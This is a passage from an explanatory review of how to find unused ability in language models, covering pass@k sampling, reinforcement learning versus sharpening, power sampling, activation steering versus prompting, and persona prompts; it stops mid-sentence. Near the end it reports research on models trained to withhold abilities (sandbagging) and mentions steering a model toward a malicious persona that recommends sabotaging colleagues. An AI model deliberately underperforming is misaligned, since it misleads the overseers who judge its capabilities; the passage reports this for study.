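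## What sampling many answers can and cannot show

Researchers can also look for unused ability without examining activations, by sampling many answers to the same question. A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail on most single attempts, and a model that guesses blindly will get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it can still miss an ability the model has, because it never produces an answer that starts with the second most probable token.

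### At least one success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each draw is independent and succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of seeing the answer at least once is about 63%, so an answer that rarely appears in a single try will probably appear in a hundred.

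Researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, 78% of the groups of five include a correct one. They then average this share over all the problems in a test. The average can rise steeply with k. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 19% with one attempt and 63% with 32 across five benchmarks.

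Failure is harder to interpret than success. If each draw has a small probability p of succeeding, the chance that N draws all fail is about e^(−Np), which drops to 5% when Np is about 3. So after N failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. After 1,000 failures, that limit is 0.3%, but p could still be 0.1%, in which case 10,000 draws would almost certainly include a success. In *Inside-Out*, some of the facts that probes detected never came up in 1,000 answers.

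Sampling more answers also makes it more likely that one is right by luck. Answers in the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. High pass@k is better evidence on programming tasks, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely. This greatly improves pass@1. The improvement could come from new ability or from sharpening, which means making the model more likely to write good answers it could already produce.

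Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and questions about images by comparing models before and after such training. The trained models did better at small k, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

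For example, suppose the starting model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the trained model scores 60% and the starting model 10%, but at k = 50 the starting model scores 99% and the trained model still scores 60%. Training has made the model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this during one training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

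They also found that the starting model gave the trained model's answers high probabilities, similar to those of its own more typical answers, but they tested this on only two problems. Their comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one, is more informative. A distilled model scored well above its starting model at every k, so pass@k can detect an improvement that goes beyond sharpening.

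The main objection is that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME problems up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems.

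Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that 30% of attempts use valid reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41. Valid attempts score 0.49 above that on average and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training favours valid reasoning.

The two groups disagree about how often the starting models reached correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but they used a language model with 8 billion weights to judge them and manually checked some of the hardest problems. Luck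 probably inflates the starting models' scores on AIME at very large k, but it doesn't explain most of their successes on easier problems.

Part of the improvement from reinforcement learning has nothing to do with solving harder problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning, and split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

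- **Finishing:** the model reaches an answer before it runs out of tokens.
- **Reliability:** the model is right more often when it finishes.
- **Reach:** the model solves problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where training had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models improved from 44% to 80% when given 64,000 tokens, passing the trained models' 68%. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the improvement was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem was out of reach, but more attempts would leave fewer problems to count, which makes the small figure more convincing.

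Other results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered incorrectly with greedy decoding before training but correctly afterward. The original model solved all of them within 64 samples. On factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that the trained models had a clear lead at up to 64 samples, but that it narrowed as the number of samples approached 256.

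One exception is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications of programs. The trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, and its starting model solved 85.7% with 256 samples. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still closing as the number of samples grew, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to lucky guesses.

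The order of training seems to matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), pass@32 fell when reinforcement learning came after training on worked solutions, but rose when it came directly after the model's initial training on text.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what it samples. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and writes eight answers per training step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8%. When all eight fail, they receive the same reward, so GRPO, a common training method, does not favor any of them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that models learned a new action only after it had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addressed this problem by giving models some guidance from a teacher on a few problems at the edge of their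 ability. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

The difference between adding ability and sharpening it is partly a matter of degree. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model could in principle sample any correct answer even before training. But if training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, finding that solution beforehand would have taken an unrealistic number of samples. Most of the evidence above involves much smaller changes, where tens or hundreds of samples were enough.

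### Sharpening without training

If training mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, researchers should be able to get much of the benefit by sharpening them directly. The simplest method is to lower the temperature, a number that divides every score before softmax. Dividing by the temperature is equivalent to raising each next-token probability to the power 1/temperature and then rescaling the results so they sum to 1. For example, a temperature of 1/4 raises each probability to the fourth power before rescaling.

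Temperature acts on one token at a time, without accounting for what is likely to follow. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to the chosen exponent. The two methods differ, for example, when the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally likely continuations but B has only one.

| Complete answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature, exponent 4 | Power sampling, exponent 4 |
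|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its first continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| A, then its second continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B, then its only continuation | 40% | 16% | 61% |

The most likely answer begins with B. Low temperature weights the first tokens by 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴, which makes B rarer. Power sampling weights whole answers, so the totals are 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for the other token and 0.4⁴ for B, and it picks B about 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore choose a token that leads to one likely line of reasoning more often than a token that leads to many less likely ones.

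Exact power sampling would require the probability of every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it by repeated rewriting. Their program takes a draft, picks a random position, and lets the model write the text again from there. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, (p(new) / p(old))⁴ × q(old | new) / q(new | old))

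Here p is the model's probability for the whole text so far, and q is the chance that the rewriting step would turn one version into the other. If the q terms cancel, the program always accepts a new version more probable than the old one, and accepts one that is half as probable one time in 16. It never checks whether an answer is correct. The program extends the draft in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewriting attempts per block, so it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

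These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so the programming and science benchmarks also test how well the training carries over.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
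| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The same weights can therefore do much better than they do with ordinary sampling. But low temperature alone produced about two thirds of the improvement from training on MATH500, so only the remaining few points depended on comparing whole answers. Power sampling's largest reported win over reinforcement learning, by 60 percentage points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is also misleading, because the mathematics training had reduced that model's score from 21% to 13%.

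A year later, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on three newer pairs of models. It improved pass@1 on the same mathematics benchmark by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points. Their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, which partly explains why this gain is smaller than the 25 points in the table. Karan and Du's own gains over low-temperature sampling on this benchmark were 3 to 8 points. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts, against 408 for ordinary sampling, so its benefit came from greater reliability.

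On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did not match the gains from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on the 2024 contest with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 contest, power sampling did better than ordinary sampling but about as well as greedy decoding. The method seems to work badly on long texts. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in endless repetition. These results do not rule out that the starting model could produce better answers that this sampler failed to find.

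Zhang and colleagues then tested which of the trained model's token choices mattered. They ran both models side by side and used the starting model's tokens except where the trained model preferred a different one, which happened at about 4% of positions. Average accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The responses also became nearly twice as long, since each substituted token changed the text that the starting model continued from.

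Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised accuracy by 3.2 points to 13.2% without any other help. This word contains no information about the answer, so the gain counts as unused ability in the starting model. Gains from the later borrowed tokens can't be counted the same way, because choosing those tokens requires the trained weights. The trained model also often writes "Wait", but a simple rule that forced this word at fixed kinds of places reduced accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit seems to come from a suitable token at the right moment.

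The mixture of the two models also found more solutions over many attempts:

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Starting model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The starting and trained models perform equally well at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture leads both there, but only its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable. Higher accuracy on the first attempt evidently does not require the loss of variety that usually comes with training.

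Power sampling may also work for a simpler reason than its theory suggests. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers do not come close to sampling with the intended probabilities when given a realistic amount of computing. Two versions of a long passage can differ in probability by a factor of many thousands, so the acceptance rule almost always keeps the more probable one and the exponent makes little difference.

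A cruder method did about as well. It generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept only copies of the four most probable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500 with this method, compared with 70.6% with a newer power sampler, 63.1% with low-temperature sampling and 39.0% with ordinary sampling.

To test the theory itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully, using only the starting model's own probabilities as the reward. This helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the version without instruction training ended up giving very short answers. Every added token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the most probable answer is often short.

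Strong sharpening reduced the instruction-trained model's pass@k on MATH500, as one would expect from a narrower range of answers. But sharpening with an exponent of only 1.5 increased pass@k at large k. It made some rarely sampled solutions easier to find, without any outside information about which answers were right. This is good evidence that the model had latent ability, though the result covers only one model and one benchmark.

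Sharpening matters mostly at a small number of positions. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that most tokens in reasoning are nearly certain and that the uncertain ones occur in clusters. They changed power sampling so that most of its rewrites start just before those clusters. Their version ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and matched or improved its accuracy in many tests.

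### Feeding back more than one token

Sampling also discards information at every step. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible next words, the program writes one, and the text doesn't record the other. Later positions can still use attention to read some of the activations behind the choice, but the input to the next position is the same as if the chosen word had been certain.

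Soft thinking keeps the alternatives by feeding back a mixture. Instead of the starting vector of one token, the next position receives an average of the starting vectors e of all the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

The model reasons with such mixtures and then writes its final answer in ordinary tokens. Supporters of the idea hoped that this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested it on three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. These are the average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

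| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

Wu and colleagues examined almost a million reasoning steps from QwQ to find out why the mixtures did not help. At each step, they compared the model's next prediction after the mixture with its predictions after the most probable token alone and after the second most probable token alone. The mixture nearly always gave almost the same prediction as the top token. The second token often led to a completely different prediction, so the mixture had not preserved that alternative.

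They then used the logit lens to examine the model's layers as it processed mixtures of 60% one token and 40% another. Signs of both tokens' continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, after which the 60% token's continuation grew stronger and the other faded. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two countries, the blend similarly settled close to one of them by the middle layers.

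Soft thinking therefore behaves much like greedy decoding. At each step, the most probable token determines the next prediction. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities before mixing, so that different tokens had the most weight in different runs. This version did better than both plain soft thinking and ordinary reasoning in tokens. Because the improvement came with added randomness, it is not evidence that a single run followed several lines of reasoning at once.

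These models were trained on single tokens, and a model trained on mixtures of tokens might use mixtures differently. The result also doesn't rule out a model considering several options at once. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote a line of verse. Those alternatives arose inside the network from an ordinary prompt, while soft thinking gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

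### States that sampling never enters

All samples from one prompt have identical activations on the prompt's tokens, and they differ only once the program has drawn a first token. From then on, each sample produces new internal states in the model, but only those that its own text can produce. Changing the temperature or the exponent changes how often each text appears, but not what the network computes from it.

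Sampling therefore shows only what a model writes from the internal states it enters. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, more samples would have measured how often the models wrote "an" before "accountant", but could not have shown that strengthening the models' weak features for "accountant" would make "an" much more likely. A thousand failed samples are evidence that a model rarely succeeds with a particular prompt and sampling method, but a different prompt or a direct change to the activations could put the same weights into a state from which the right answer is likely.

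## Which internal states a prompt can produce

An internal state is prompt-reachable if some text input produces it without any intervention on the activations. Steering may also create states that are not prompt-reachable. If steering improves an answer, a prompt alone may or may not be able to produce the same improvement.

### More possible states than prompts

Every prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable. This means a single list could in principle contain them all, starting with the one-token prompts, then the two-token ones. Activations, at least in theory, are vectors of real numbers, and no list can contain every real number. An activation drawn at random from a bell curve therefore has zero probability of exactly matching one that a prompt produces.

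A prompt could still produce a state very close to one that no prompt produces exactly. Fractions, like prompts, are countable, yet every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it.

Real computers round their numbers, which makes both sets finite. The activation in the earlier example has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits. There are then more prompts than possible activations only when the prompts are at least 7,711 tokens long. There are too few prompts shorter than 482 tokens to produce even every pattern of positive and negative signs among the 8,192 numbers. Short prompts therefore cannot produce most possible activations. But most of those activations would probably be meaningless to the model, and we cannot tell by counting whether a prompt can produce the particular states that steering creates.

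### Different prompts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is injective. "Almost surely" means with probability one when training starts from random weights. The proof has four steps:

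1. Take two prompts and let h be the squared distance between their last-token activations. The prompts are fixed, so h depends only on the model's weights.
2. The network's components are smooth in a strong sense, called real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly around every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
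3. One example is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, let the weights switch off everything except the tokens' starting vectors. If they differ earlier, let an attention head copy the first differing token to the end.
4. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making h equal zero. A training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without. Trained weights avoid the set as well.

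Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions by comparing the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found that no two were identical in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

The proof assumes real numbers and smooth training. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), a follow-up, notes that these assumptions leave out low-precision training and clipping of weights or gradients. With rounding, the result cannot hold for every prompt. In the illustration above, there are more prompts of 7,711 tokens than activations, so some prompts must share an activation. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, so rounding does not seem to matter much for ordinary prompts.

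SIPIT, a method for recovering a prompt from its activations, needs the activations of one layer at every position. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, keeps that token, and does the same at the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error.

When a prompt fails, the reason is therefore seldom that the model's state has lost information about the prompt. The model may still be unable to use that information. A program that tests one token after another can detect a difference between two activations that is far too small to change the next word.

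### Steered states that match no prompt

Injectivity rules out two prompts for one state, but it leaves open whether every state has a prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied this second question for steering. A function is surjective if it reaches every possible output. They write steering as

steered activation at position i = F(steered activations before i, token i) + λv

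where F is the network's ordinary computation up to the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and λ its strength. The steering applies at every position, so each steered activation also depends on the earlier ones. They prove three results, all with probability one:

| Steering vector | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | The steered activation matches no prompt's activation |
| Difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts | The same, if the prompts in each set vary in length and wording |
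| Chosen to force a match with another prompt at one position | The match breaks at the next position |

The second result covers steering vectors made in the most common way, by subtracting one average of activations from another. Its proof reuses the argument for injectivity. Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation at position i of one prompt and the ordinary activation at position k of another. The steering vector is a smooth function of the weights, as the activations are, so g is too. Then g is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, and finding one set of weights where g is above zero rules out the first case.

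When i and k differ, Mishra and colleagues choose weights that erase all information except the position. An activation at position i is then a fixed vector Pᵢ, one at position k is Pₖ, and those at all other positions are zero. The steering vector depends only on how many prompts in each set have length i or k. Let zₖ be the share of the first set with length k minus the share of the second set with that length, and define zᵢ in the same way. The distance between the two activations is then the length of

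(1 − zₖ)Pₖ − (1 + zᵢ)Pᵢ

Because Pₖ and Pᵢ point in different directions, this is zero only if zₖ is 1 and zᵢ is −1. That would require every prompt in the first set to have length k and every prompt in the second set to have length i. Real sets of prompts vary in length, so g is above zero for these weights. Similar constructions cover the cases where i and k are equal.

This gives a probability of zero for each pair of a prompt and a position. There are only countably many such pairs, so their probabilities still add up to zero. No prompt of any length should therefore match the steered state exactly.

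Mishra and colleagues then tried to recover prompts from steered activations with SIPIT. They steered Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B with a vector that gives the model a malicious persona. SIPIT recovered the test prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one.

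The researchers next made the method accept the nearest token at each position. In most cases this returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. One prompt asked how to get ahead in a career quickly. Llama normally advised setting clear goals, but with steering it recommended sabotaging colleagues. The nearest prompt to the steered state was the same question, which produced the ordinary advice.

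This test searches only a small part of the space of possible prompts. SIPIT tries only prompts of the same length as the original, and it fixes each token before trying the next. It would therefore miss a longer prompt that starts with an instruction, which could come closer to the target state. Only the proof rules out an exact match from a longer prompt, and it does not limit how close such a prompt can come.

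### Why an exact match is a demanding test

The theorem would also apply to steering too weak to change the model's behavior. For example, adding a random vector with a length of one billionth to an activation almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. The lack of an exact match therefore cannot by itself show that steering has put the model into an unusual condition. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could bring the model to a steered state.

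The same behaviour can also come from many different states. With greedy decoding, the model writes "Canberra" whenever that word has the highest score, which is true across a region of activations. Prompts can produce only a countable set of states, but some of these can easily lie in that region, and a prompt needs to reach only one of them to get the behaviour.

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested whether a prompt could reproduce the activations produced by a vector that makes a model answer in German. He added the vector at the few positions between the user's message and the answer, and recorded the resulting activations. He then used a program to search for a short piece of text that brought the activations at those positions as close as possible to the recorded ones. Gemma-2-2B answered 27 of 30 English questions in German with the vector, and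 26 with text found separately for each question.

A single text used for all questions worked on 73% of new questions. When another language model rewrote the text to be readable halfway through the search, the final version worked on 97%, although its activations were about as far from the recorded ones. Closeness to the steered state therefore predicted poorly whether a text had the same effect. Answering in German is also an easy case, since a plain request would normally be enough. Text can reproduce this one steering effect, but there might be no equivalent text for a vector whose effect is harder to put into words.

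Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked in the opposite direction and asked when steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, from earlier positions. Adding a prompt token p puts one more value into the average. Changing an existing token t can have the same effect if its new weight and value are

new weight = weight of t + weight of p

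new value = (weight of t × value of t + weight of p × value of p) / new weight

For example, if t has weight 1 and p has weight 3, the changed token needs weight 4 and a value equal to one quarter of t's value plus three quarters of p's. Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector can do this exactly, under the mild condition that some change to the token alters its weight without altering its value.

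This equivalence holds for one head at one layer, when a particular later position reads from it. The same vector also works for some other readers. For the rest, the error is at most proportional to how far they are from that group. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, matching became harder with more prompt tokens or more steered positions. They do not extend the result to a whole model, where a change at one layer alters what every later layer receives.

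### Prompting and steering as changes in one belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) compares the two methods by their effects on behaviour. It treats a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am speaking as this persona". In this account, examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes the degree of belief the model starts with.

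Their equation comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much better it explains the evidence than its alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, while a and γ measure how strongly the model responds to each method. A positive α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The steering term is linear because the researchers assume that the model represents the concept along one direction, so each step along it adds the same amount. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which gives an S-shaped curve.

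The equation also predicts how many examples bring the model to even odds:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In an invented case with a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, steering and examples can replace each other as follows:

| Steering strength | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| −1 | 36 |
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 |

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They used five personas that the model rarely adopts by itself, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona. They estimated the four constants from some steering strengths and predicted the model's average probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for these probabilities and 0.97 for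 the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not.

The first correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an S-shaped curve easily fits behaviour that rises smoothly from almost never to almost always. The second is better evidence that the two effects add together, because it depends on how steering moves the turning point. The equation describes averages rather than single answers, and it fails when steering is too strong. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

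Bigelow and colleagues also chose behaviours that the model could already perform once it had enough examples, so their equation describes which of two available behaviours the model selects. It may not apply to a hard mathematics problem, where a stronger "belief" that the model is good at mathematics would not necessarily give it the missing step.

The two papers can both be right. In the invented case, 16 examples without steering and 4 examples with a steering strength of 1 give the same odds, while the theorem of Mishra and colleagues implies that the internal states differ. Mishra and colleagues call the belief model a useful abstraction but reject the idea that the two methods work the same way inside the network. Equal odds may be enough for someone who wants a better answer, but the difference in states matters more to someone who wants to know how the model computes it.

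### How a prompt's effect varies from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what an instruction does to a model's activations. They first let the model write an answer with an instruction in the prompt, for example to be sycophantic, which means flattering the user and agreeing with them. They then ran the same answer through the model again without the instruction and subtracted:

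effect at token i = activation with the instruction − activation without it

The answer's text was identical in both runs, so any difference came from the instruction. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but the instruction's effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have become more or less sycophantic. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

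To imitate this pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte trained a form of steering that sets its own strength at each token:

new activation = activation + α × ReLU(w · activation + b) × z

The vector z is the steering direction, and α sets the overall strength. The middle part is a small probe that uses the activation to calculate how much of z to add, which can be zero. Training adjusted z, w and b to match the activations that the instruction had produced.

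They compared the methods on three traits: sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. The table shows, on a 100-point scale, how strongly the answers expressed the traits when they were as coherent as prompted answers.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
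| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Varying the strength helped most when steering was limited to one layer. With steering in every layer, a constant strength did almost as well, perhaps because later layers move its effect to the tokens where it belongs. Heyman and Vandeputte saw signs of this in the activations. When they steered one layer at a constant strength, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than without steering, but they moved closer in later layers.

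They also measured how far apart these states are, using sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, and compared the distances with those between states produced by five differently worded instructions for the trait. From layer 10 onwards, trained steering in every layer came closer to a prompted state than equivalent instructions did. The mismatch between steered and prompted states is therefore small relative to the variation between equivalent prompts, but this result covers only steering trained to imitate a prompt. Other vectors may produce states much further from prompted ones.

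Prompts did better on instructions about format, such as writing a given number of sections. A single direction could not carry all of this information, and some of the instructions include a number that the steering never received. Combining the two methods worked best. A program checked whether each answer followed its instruction:

| Model | Prompt | Steering at one layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
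| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% |

The weights were the same in every column, so the prompts alone had not used some of the models' ability to follow these instructions. Combining prompts with steering made the text less coherent, by 6 points out of 100 in Mistral but only 0.2 in Gemma-2-9B. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the researchers trained the steering on examples of these kinds of instruction and did not search for better prompts.

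### Whether expert personas raise accuracy

Many users try to get better answers by giving the model a role. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommend this in their guidance, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. If such a prompt could bring out knowledge the model would otherwise leave unused, it should improve accuracy on questions with known answers.

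Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions. Personas with expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did.

A persona can therefore suppress knowledge more easily than add it, possibly because current models already answer as a well-informed speaker would, which leaves an expert persona little to change. An instruction can load the concepts it names into the workspace, but "physics expert" does not name the particular law or fact a question requires. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less now than people assumed when language models first came out.

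In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks. Giving a model's persona more education, more specialisation or a field closer to the task sometimes improved results, but on many tasks it had little or no consistent effect. Irrelevant details about the persona lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. The researchers tried several ways of making models ignore such details, but these worked only for the largest and most capable models.

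The type of task may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since a prompt can make an answer sound more expert without making it more correct. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert prompts consistently helped with safety and with the kinds of answer people prefer, but reduced accuracy on tests of stored knowledge such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also describes the earlier findings as mixed, and judges open-ended answers on several aspects of quality instead of accuracy alone.

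These studies cover only persona prompts. A persona's failure is not evidence against worked examples, relevant definitions or requests for intermediate steps, which give the model something specific to use. Irrelevant details in a prompt can greatly change the same model's score, which is a reason to try more than one wording.

### How much a failed prompt can tell us

A run of failed samples puts an upper limit on the chance of success because the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Failed prompts give no comparable limit, since nobody draws them at random from all possible prompts, and a hundred attempts may be variations on one idea. Their failure is stronger evidence that no prompt would work if they take different approaches and the same prompts succeed on similar tasks.

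Some researchers test elicitation methods on models they have trained to withhold a known ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting and further training easily brought out the ability in earlier models of this kind. The paper's newer model kept withholding answers through repeated prompting, although its hidden reasoning still contained them, but it was less resistant to further training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports that training brought out hidden abilities, but warns that models that need a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

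If a model has been trained to resist prompts, a failed prompt is almost no evidence that it lacks an ability. The same failure is stronger evidence for most models, which have had no such training. Success after further training is also hard to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. Finke and colleagues did not test steering, so their results do not show whether it would have worked where prompts failed.

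Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can sometimes show whether an ability is already present. If a model fails a problem on every prompt tried but solves it when steered with a general direction, one that does not encode the answer, then its weights were already capable of solving it. This would not show whether any text could have had the same effect. Mishra and colleagues warn against assuming that it could, and their theorem does not prove that it couldn't. In practice, a user without access to the activations cannot use an ability that no known prompt brings out, even if it is stored in the weights.

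## Turning one internal direction up or down

Researchers have steered models towards hundreds of concepts. Steering mostly changes the topic and tone of a model's answers, and often makes them less accurate. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers trained the direction itself to produce correct answers, and accuracy rose sharply.

### How researchers make a steering vector

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h at one or more layers:

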